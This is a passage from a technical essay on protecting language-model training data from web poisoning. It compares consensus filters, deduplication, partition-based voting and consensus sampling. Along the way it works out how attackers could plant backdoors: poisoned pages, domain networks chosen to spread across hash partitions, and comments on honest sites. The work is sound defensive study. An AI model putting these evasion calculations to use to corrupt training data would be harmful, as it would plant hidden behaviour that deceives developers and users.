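A new finding first appears on one page. Thirty news sites may carry the university's press release the next day, but a developer who merges copies would count them as one source. The finding would pass only after another group had repeated the work, which can take years. The NSA and its partners recommend consensus in the same document in which they ask for training data that is "representative of the totality of the information relevant to any given topic". A strict threshold makes that hard to achieve.

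The rule puts corrections at a disadvantage because fewer sites repeat them. Suppose 40 newspapers print an agency story with a wrong casualty figure, and three later print the correction. If the developer requires a claim to appear on five domains, only the wrong figure passes. If the developer instead counts all copies of an agency story as one source, neither figure passes, which at least keeps the wrong one out.

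Merging copies doesn't help with a mistake that many people honestly believe. Suppose 60 site owners have each written that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, and 25 have written that it lasts for months. Both claims pass a threshold of 5 sites, but only the false one passes a threshold of 30. The owners are unrelated and each wrote their own text, so they would pass an independence check.

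### What a model learns from rare pages

The harm from discarding a rare page depends on whether the model would have learned anything from it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of that time, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, since a manual check found that only about 60% of the documents contained relevant information. People did best on the questions with the fewest such documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

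Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on questions that had had only a few, because the original model had mostly got those wrong too. A model like that loses little factual knowledge when rare pages are discarded.

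Discarding content seen only once probably loses more useful knowledge now than it used to. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, it gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had the model complete it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, including nearly as many rare ones as popular ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, they still failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when asked ordinary questions, and they did much worse on rare facts. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly.

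So recent models do store rare facts, and a developer who removes the pages may remove facts the model would have learned. But the test can't show how well models learn from a single page, because many websites copy Wikipedia, and even its obscure facts may have appeared in the training data many times.

Some evidence also suggests that facts seen only once help models make discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied how many of the training facts appeared exactly once. They counted how often the models produced correct answers that scientists had published only after the models' training data ended. Models trained with more of these single-appearance facts consistently made more discoveries.

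Their explanation is statistical. If many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others, and a well-calibrated model will leave room for them. Let μ be the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training documents. Leaving out the terms for calibration and sampling error, the expected chance D that the model's next statement is a discovery satisfies

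α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ,

where α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a plausible new statement is true, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that aren't plausible at all. With μ = 0.3, α = 0.2, β = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, D lies between 3% and 18%. Halving μ halves both limits.

The same theory links these facts to false statements. If half of the plausible new statements are true, the model should produce one plausible falsehood for every new true statement. The results also don't directly measure how much the consensus rule would harm a model. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared datasets with more and fewer facts that appear only once. A developer who requires two sites to state a fact and then keeps one copy would be making a different change, because the corpus would be full of facts that the model sees once but the web repeated.

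### Count the sites, then keep one copy

Developers have good reasons to remove repeated documents. According to earlier research reviewed in *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), models memorise a passage more readily the more often it appears in their training data, and larger models memorise more. *K2-V2* adds that repeats can worsen a model's performance on new text partway through training, and that copies of test questions in the training data make test scores misleading. Repeats also use up computing time.

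The consensus rule needs those repeats as evidence, but only until the developer has counted them. The developer can group the copies from all the releases, list the independent sites in each group, apply the threshold, and keep one copy for training.

Most pipelines remove duplicates without recording where they came from, so the finished corpus doesn't show how many sites once carried a document. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline that removed 66% of its documents as exact copies, leaving 12.7 billion, and then removed near-copies, leaving 9.8 billion. But a record can be kept even when most of the data is duplicated. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus built from 26 crawls of the German academic web, reduced nearly two billion captures to 121.9 million unique texts and recorded the origin of every duplicate removed.

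Olmo 3 and K2-V2 both give priority to the most recent version when only one copy in a group is kept, which helps an attacker who publishes an altered copy last. Keeping the exact wording shared by the largest number of independent sites would be safer.

The closest published practice to the consensus rule comes from Salesforce. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, record how many Common Crawl releases contain a document and how many different domains carry it. They use these counts, along with automatic classifier scores, as signs of quality. They also keep several near-copies of each document so that they can use different versions if they decide to repeat it. A developer could use the domain count for a consensus rule too, after merging domains with the same owner.

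### Repeat counts as weights

Some developers use the number of copies to decide how often to repeat a document in training. For web pages in TxT360, the recipe in *K2-V2* repeats a document 3 times if it had 2 to 5 copies, 5 times for up to 100 copies, 8 times for up to 1,000 and 10 times for more than that. Documents without copies stay in the corpus, so this method discards much less than a strict threshold would.

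But these counts don't measure agreement between websites. *TxT360* gives an example record for a page about televisions that had 166 copies in 57 crawls. The record lists how many copies came from each crawl, but not how many websites had them. *K2-V2* found that small groups of copies were often versions of one page, such as a staff list that changed over the years, and that groups of 1,000 or more were usually standard text such as disclaimers.

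Weighting by copies also makes poisoning slightly easier. If each page counted once, an attacker who wants a model to train on poisoned text 250 times would need 250 different pages. With this recipe, the attacker could publish 84 texts on two pages each, 168 pages in all, and the model would train on each text three times, for a total of 252. Both copies of a text could be on the same website.

Some evidence supports treating repetition as a sign of quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing near-duplicates across 96 Common Crawl releases, starting with the newest, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest releases. For one release from 2013, the paper compares a model trained on the surviving text with one trained on the deleted text, after removing repeats within the deleted text. The surviving text produced the worse model and contained more advertisements, lists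 of keywords and badly formatted pages. Removing duplicates separately within each release worked better, and FineWeb uses that method.

Pages that never reappear are worse on average, so losing them to a consensus rule is less serious than their number suggests. But the rule also discards the good pages among them, whereas a quality filter can remove lists of keywords and keep a local history society's only article.

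A very high number of copies can also be a sign of low quality. *FineWeb2* measured how often its quality filters rejected documents with different numbers of copies. In most of the languages checked, the filters rejected both unrepeated documents and the most repeated ones more often than average. *FineWeb2* therefore gave the highest weight, 10, to the number of copies with the lowest rejection rate, and a weight of 1 to any number that did worse than average. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives more weight to larger groups of copies but caps the weight for very large ones, which it treats as a sign of spam or standard text.

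In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) come close to testing how a consensus rule would affect a model's abilities. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens chosen in different ways from a corpus of 3.8 trillion. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| How they chose the documents | Average score on 22 tasks | MMLU |
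|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Remove duplicates, then choose at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Choose at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Require at least seven copies, then keep one | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Rank by both copies and a quality score, then keep one copy of the best | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Keeping one copy of each document that appears at least seven times works like a consensus rule with a threshold of seven, except that it counts copies instead of independent sites. This filter removed over 96% of the documents, and models trained on the rest scored about as well as models trained on a random selection. That is encouraging, but the models needed less than 4% of the corpus, so they had enough text even after filtering. A developer who wanted to train on trillions of tokens would run short. The tests also mostly measure common abilities, which are the least likely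 to suffer when rare pages are removed.

There is another reason to be cautious about the 45.8. Fang and colleagues also report a method that sounds almost identical to the one with that score, which keeps one copy of each of the documents with the most copies. It scores 41.7 and 28.5, the same as removing duplicates and choosing at random, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

### What to do with an unsupported page

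Excluding every page that fails the threshold is the only simple policy that completely stops an attacker with a single website. It suits a developer who needs a small corpus on well-covered subjects and has far more text than the model can use, but for a general model it would discard most of the web.

Giving unsupported pages less weight keeps some of them but is a weak defence. If each page has a one in ten chance of entering the corpus, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in it can publish 2,500 on one domain. Limiting each domain to ten candidates would force the attacker to use 250 domains, which would cost $3,000 a year at $12 each. But it would also limit the corpus to about 33 million unsupported pages, an average of at most one from each of the 33.1 million domains in the August 2026 Common Crawl release.

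Instead of discarding a page that no other site supports, a developer could keep it and put the website's name, or a note about the lack of support, in front of the text during training. The model might then learn to rely less on such text. Nijkamp and colleagues already store each document's address, crawl date and hash, so the labels would take little extra work to produce. It is unclear whether a label would weaken a backdoor, because the model would still see the trigger followed by the planted behaviour.

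People can inspect only a small part of the content that lacks support. If 70% of the 2.14 billion pages in the August release lacked support, reading them for 30 seconds each would occupy about 6,250 people for a year. Checking a few pages from each site takes less time but is easy to evade. If 1% of a site's pages are poisoned, a reader who checks 20 at random has an 82% chance of seeing none of them. Inspection is more practical for languages with few pages. At that pace, one person could read 10,000 pages in about 83 hours, and 1,665 of the language and script combinations in FineWeb2 have fewer documents than that. The reader would have to know the language, and might still miss a harmful command in a plausible technical note.

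The developer can also accept unsupported pages from chosen sites, such as university archives, court records or a regional newspaper. This would save many original documents with little effort. It does bring back the list of trusted domains that Carlini and colleagues called ad hoc, and a trusted site can still carry a stranger's comment or lose its domain to a new owner. But the list would only need to cover the gaps left by the consensus rule. For a general corpus, it seems sensible to use chosen sites and inspection for rare subjects and languages, and to set a strict limit on how many other unsupported pages each domain can contribute.

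### Records, public logs and credentials

Whichever pages the developer accepts, they can hash each copy when they store it and check the hash before training to confirm that nobody has altered the copy. SHA-256 hashes for all 2.14 billion pages would take up only about 68 gigabytes.

The NSA and its partners also recommend keeping a signed record to which users can only add entries. If somebody crops an image, for example, the new version gets its own entry. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run and stops the run if the check fails. For a consensus rule, the record should also list the sites whose votes got each page accepted. If researchers later expose a network of fake sites, the developer can subtract its votes and find every page that no longer meets the threshold. A model already trained on those pages would still need separate treatment.

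Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of what datasets contain, modelled on certificate transparency, which logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. For an image dataset, each entry would hold an image's address, caption and hash. Users could confirm that they had all received the same dataset, and anyone could look for false captions and expired addresses. A log would also show attackers which of their pages had got into the dataset, but the benefit of outside scrutiny probably outweighs this.

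Content credentials could help with original photographs. They are attached to a media file and give cryptographically protected information about who made it and how it has been edited. A developer could accept a picture that appears on only one site if its credentials come from a photographer or agency the developer trusts. The NSA and its partners point out that credentials don't show whether the content is true. An attacker can also sign a picture, and a genuine signature on a photograph doesn't make another site's caption correct.

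### Doing without web-crawled data

The agencies advise organisations without the resources for the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled datasets "until some sort of trust infrastructure can be implemented". They don't say what that infrastructure would have to include. The advice is easy to follow and probably right for a hospital that wants to train a small model on its own records.

Doing without web-crawled text is much harder for anyone building a general language model. Common Crawl text, together with questions and answers generated from it, made up 73% of the training mix in *K2-V2*. Without that data, the developers would have had to find trillions of tokens elsewhere or train on far less.

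An organisation that avoids web-crawled data by using another company's model still depends on that company's checks. The agencies recommend asking for a formal certification that the data and the model are free from known compromised data. This is useful, but a supplier could honestly sign it without ever having checked for poisoned data.

### Testing the filter

The agencies also want suppliers of datasets and models to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. A developer can get this evidence by planting harmless items, like facts about invented villages, in a private copy of the crawl and counting how many the filter accepts. The items should never go on the live web, where other developers' crawlers could collect them.

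The developer should add the items to the raw pages, before text extraction, so that they go through the whole pipeline. Each item also needs realistic links, dates and registration details, because the independence check uses them. It is better to track the items in a separate list of record numbers than to put a code word in their text, because the filter might group or reject items that share a code word.

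The developer also needs a random sample of real pages that people have checked by hand, to measure how much good content the filter discards. The results below are invented, for a threshold of five:

| Test items | Number tested | Number accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted on one site | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Planted copies on five sites with signs of a common owner | 300 | 12 | 4% |
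| Planted rewrites on five sites with no visible connection | 300 | 276 | 92% |
| Planted comments on five honest sites | 300 | 213 | 71% |
| Good pages on widely covered subjects | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| Good specialist and local pages | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| Good pages in small languages | 300 | 15 | 5% |

The filter accepted 34% of the good pages in the test, but that isn't the share it would keep in the whole corpus. If 15% of the good pages there are on widely covered subjects, 75% are specialist or local and 10% are in small languages, it would keep

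0.15 × 85% + 0.75 × 12% + 0.10 × 5% = 22%

and lose 78%.

Single-site attacks may still sometimes work, even though none of the 300 items in the first row was accepted. When no items are accepted, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number tested, which is 1% here. At that rate, an attacker could get 250 documents accepted by publishing 25,000. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need to plant about 3,000 items and see none accepted.

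For the other attacks, the pass rate determines how many documents an attacker must publish. To get 250 documents past the filter, an attacker would have to publish 6,250 documents (31,250 pages) on the sites with a common owner, but only 272 documents (1,360 pages) on the five sites with no visible connection.

The developer should also compare the pass rates for planted and good items. A filter that deleted 78% of the corpus at random would accept 22% of both. This one accepts 92% of the planted rewrites on unconnected sites, about four times the rate for good pages. Against that attack, the filter would make things worse, because the amount of poison would fall by only 8% while its share of the corpus would roughly quadruple.

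The test is worth running at several thresholds. Training two small models on equal amounts of text, one filtered and one unfiltered, could then show how much the lost pages contributed. The questions used to compare the models should cover rare facts, because questions about common facts could miss most of the damage. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on the same data and found that most did about equally well on common facts but differed clearly on rare ones.

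## Taking the vote across models instead of web pages

A developer can keep the unsupported pages that the consensus rule would discard and look for agreement among models instead. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and uses whichever answer gets the most votes. Poison in a few parts then changes a few votes but not the result. However, splitting the data makes the models weaker, and an attacker with enough websites can still change the result.

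In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners similarly recommend combining "multiple, distinct AI models" to reach a consensus prediction, because malicious inputs may affect only some of the models. They don't say that the models should learn from different data, which matters most here. If ten models with different designs all train on one Common Crawl release that contains 250 poisoned documents, they could all learn the same backdoor.

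### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

Levine and Feizi (2020) gave this idea a mathematical guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method is for classifiers, which are models that choose one label from a fixed list.

The developer first uses a hash function to turn each training item into a number, then divides that number by the number of parts. The remainder determines which part the item goes to, so with 50 parts, an item whose hash is 1,237 goes to part 37. The hash depends only on the item itself, so adding a poisoned item can't move honest items to other parts. The developer then trains one model on each part, fixing the order of the data and the random settings so that the same part always produces the same model. Each model's answer to a question counts as one vote.

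A poisoned item can affect only the part it lands in, and so only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer stands as long as the number of corrupted parts is less than

(n₁ − n₂)/2.

Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 12, with 3 votes for other answers. Half the margin is 11.5, so 11 corrupted parts can't change the result. In the worst case they make it 24 to 23, and a twelfth could make it 23 to 24.

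The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to use this guarantee, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. If at most 11 of the parts already contain poison, clean data would have produced the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because the guarantee is only that the poison didn't change it.

The guarantee fails if any step of the preparation uses the whole dataset. Levine and Feizi found that an earlier training recipe adjusted images using averages from the full training set, so they recalculated the averages for each part. Deduplication across a whole web corpus would cause the same problem, because an attacker's copy of a page in one part could cause the original to be removed from another. The developer would have to remove duplicates within each part separately.

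### Putting each website in one part

Hashing individual pages offers no guarantee against the attacks that matter here, because 250 poisoned documents spread at random over 50 parts would reach practically every part. A developer can instead hash the registered domain, so that all of a website's pages go into the same part. The guarantee then holds up to a certain number of malicious websites, however many poisoned pages each one has. In the example, 11 malicious websites couldn't change the answer.

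Nobody appears to have tried this with websites. The closest published work is on federated learning, in which many clients, such as phones, help train a model without handing over their data. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, divide the clients into groups, train a model for each group, and take a majority vote. Their guarantee holds against a limited number of malicious clients, whatever those clients do. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) describes an earlier version that trains each model on a random selection of clients.

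Content can be used even if it appears only once. A photograph of a village fair that is on only one site goes into one part of the training data, and one model is trained on it. But if somebody asks about the fair, the other 49 models must answer without that training, and their answers may outvote the one based on the photograph. The page still improves its model's general ability to write or recognise things, but much of the specific knowledge on rare pages would still be lost later, when the models vote.

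Every model votes, even if its part of the training data contains nothing on the subject, whereas under the consensus rule most websites cast no vote on any given item. This helps against backdoors. If five parts contain a meaningless trigger string, the other 45 models were not trained on it and will probably answer the question normally. Obscure facts are harder to protect. If 45 clean models guess a little-known person's birthplace and no guess gets more than four votes, five poisoned models that give the same false answer will win.

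### Spreading a network over the parts

An attacker who buys enough domains can defeat a split by website. In the 35-to-12 example, the guarantee no longer holds once 12 parts are corrupted. If the hash function is public, the attacker can test domain names before buying them and choose 12 that land in different parts, which costs $144 a year at $12 each. If the hash is secret, some of the attacker's sites will land in the same part, so reaching 12 parts takes about 14 domains on average. Some of those parts weren't voting for the winner, so changing the answer would take about 20 domains, assuming one site can control its part's vote.

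The 40 or so Pravda sites with their own registered domains would land in about 28 of the 50 parts. A developer who knows that the sites belong together can easily put them all in one part, where they can change only one vote. Mistakes in this grouping also do less harm than under the consensus rule. Under that rule, treating two honest sites as one could keep an item out of the corpus by removing a vote it needed, but here it only puts both sites in the same part. A developer can therefore group sites on fairly weak evidence, such as registration in the same week.

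Grouping sites by owner does not stop an attacker from reaching nearly every part by posting comments on 250 honest sites. A news agency's mistake also reaches nearly every part when hundreds of newspapers copy it.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

With more parts, the vote can tolerate more corrupted ones, up to half the total, but each model has less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this on three collections of small pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of added or removed training images at which half the test pictures were still certain to get the right label.

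| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
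| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to recognize that 20 images per model were enough for a good vote. On harder images, splitting the training data into more parts reduced the protection, because weak models disagree and the winning margins shrink. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was right less than half the time even without an attack.

Later methods get stronger guarantees from the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes training several models on each item, following a fixed pattern. *Run-Off Election* (2023) describes a two-stage vote instead, and reports that reusing items across models can multiply the computation needed for training. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the original method is already close to the best possible if its models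 learn from as few examples as any model can. If that is right, most of the remaining improvement must come from models that need less data.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the method on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories. One model trained on all the data was right 52.5% of the time. Splitting the data into 3 parts reduced this to 35.9%. Splitting it into 16 parts reduced it to 18.3%, and guaranteed protection against at most eight poisoned images. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the largest number of parts that preserves accuracy is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one model needs to perform well.

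The vote often protects against more poison than the guarantee covers. With 1,281 poisoned images, each marked with a single black pixel, a backdoor worked 67% of the time on the single model and 0.35% of the time on the vote of 16. But when the mark was a conspicuous black square, the backdoor still worked on the vote 22.5% of the time with only 32 poisoned images, or about two per part, and with 1,281 the vote hardly helped. So it would be risky to assume that 250 documents are harmless because each of 50 language models is trained on only five of them.

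Splitting works worst for subjects with little data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers data about linked items. Labels and links in such data can be so scarce that only about 10 parts are practical when an attacker may poison both. The method then guarantees almost nothing against even one poisoned label or link. Many small languages would have a similar problem. If a language has 100 documents, splitting them into 50 parts leaves two for each model.

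### Why language models make it harder

Splitting a pretraining corpus among several models doesn't have to increase training compute, but it makes each model much less capable. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is enough for one model with 500 billion parameters, or, split into 50 parts, for 50 models with 10 billion parameters each. Running all 50 takes about as much compute as running the large model, but a vote among them is unlikely to solve a problem that none of them can solve alone. Fifty large models would need 50 times as much compute for every answer, and each would have too little text to learn from.

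Text is also harder to vote on than labels. Fifty models may give the same advice in fifty different wordings, so no answer gets more than one vote. Ghitu and Wicker consider voting on each token, which means all the models have to finish one token before any can start the next. They also consider voting on whole phrases, which is faster but splits the vote more as the phrases get longer.

Their largest experiment avoids much of this by fine-tuning models to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the vote choose a different valid tool call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, an answer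 took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay but would not reduce the computation needed to run 500 models.

This is the most encouraging result for language models so far, but it has little bearing on web crawls. A hundred examples per part were enough only because every model started from the same pretrained model. If a poisoned web page had put a backdoor into that pretrained model, all 500 copies would have started with that backdoor.

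When Ghitu and Wicker trained models on people's preferences between answers, they could split the data into only 20 parts. With nine changed examples, simple voting could guarantee the first token of the answer for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Voting did better against an actual attack, cutting its success rate on one model from 48.9% to 5.7% when 10% of the preference data was poisoned to promote Tesla.

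### Agreement without running every model

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the probabilities that several models give to the same answer. Their procedure picks a model at random, takes an answer from it, and accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities),

where s is the number of models that the developer assumes to be safe. If it rejects too many answers in a row, it gives none. Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third has a backdoor that makes it issue a malicious command with probability 0.9. The safe models give that command a probability of 0.0001. The chance of accepting it is 0.0001/0.3, or about 1 in 3,000. If all three models give an ordinary answer the same probability, the procedure always accepts it.

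To beat this, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more models than the developer has allowed for. But even harmless language models often give very different probabilities to the same long answer, so the procedure may rarely produce an answer.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Defense via Consensus*, where the procedure refused every request in one of their tests. Their own method checks agreement at each token during training. They fine-tune one "teacher" model on each source's data, use the teachers together to generate new training answers, and train a single "student" on those answers. In one version, the method keeps a change from the original model only if every teacher has made it. Only the student is kept after training, so running it takes no more compute than running any other model of its size.

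The test used four teacher models that had all learned to sort users' requests by intent. Up to three of them had also learned to give bad medical advice. The student models sorted 86% to 88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the original model, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5% of their answers. Even when three teachers were bad, the one good teacher was enough to block most of the harm.

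Requiring unanimity also lets one source block something useful. When three of four sources taught the models to end with a joke and the fourth did not, the unanimity rule removed the joke from all 128 answers. Requiring only three teachers to agree restored it in 104 of them. In the medical test, however, the looser rule let through 36 bad answers out of 80 when three teachers were bad.

This makes voting take much less computation when fine-tuning on data from a few known suppliers, but it isn't yet a way to pretrain on the web. The developer still has to train one model per source and run them all to write the new answers. The experiments used at most four teachers, and in the medical test, teachers in the same role shared the same data. Narang and colleagues also acknowledge that one actor who appears as several sources can manufacture the agreement their method needs.

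### What theory says about corrupt sources

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, asked how well anybody can learn from many sources when some are malicious. The task is to estimate how often each of several things occurs, such as the words that follow a certain phrase. A share ε of the sources is malicious, each source supplies m samples, and honest sources may differ from the truth by up to η. They proved that no method can reliably get the total error below

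2η + ε/√(2m),

even with an unlimited number of sources. If 10% of websites are malicious and each site supplies 50 samples, the second term is 0.01. A million more sites of the same size wouldn't reduce it, but 5,000 samples per site would cut it to 0.001. A small honest sample varies by chance, and an attacker can hide a bias within that variation. The first term is probably the larger one on the web, because honest sites differ so much. If η is 0.05, it adds 0.1.

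Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful result for training models in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. If the data come from separate sources and fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, given enough data from each source. This isn't possible when an attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the examples in a single dataset, however large. The method compares every source with the others and keeps those that closely resemble at least half of them. Any source that passes must resemble at least one honest source, so it can't do much harm.

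They also proved that merging all the sources and training on the combined data can't achieve this. Developers do roughly that with a web crawl, so this is a good reason to record which site each page came from. But the result assumes that honest sources all draw their data from the same distribution, which a cookery blog and a court archive plainly don't. It also requires a lot of data per source, and the August 2026 Common Crawl release has only about 65 pages per domain.

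Theorists usually assume an honest majority because, without one, a learner can't tell from the data which sources are honest. If half of the sources describe one world and half describe another that is equally consistent, an attacker could have written either half. Qiao and Valiant mention that the learner can instead produce several candidate answers, one of which should be right, or the developer can supply a small amount of verified data to break the tie.

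If every website's vote counted equally, an honest majority would be a safe assumption, because an attacker would need more than 16 million of the 33.1 million domains in the August release. With 50 models, the attacker needs only a majority of the parts. Each part would hold about 660,000 domains, and the guarantee treats a part as corrupt if even one of its domains is. By that standard, the 40 Pravda domains are already enough to create a dishonest majority.
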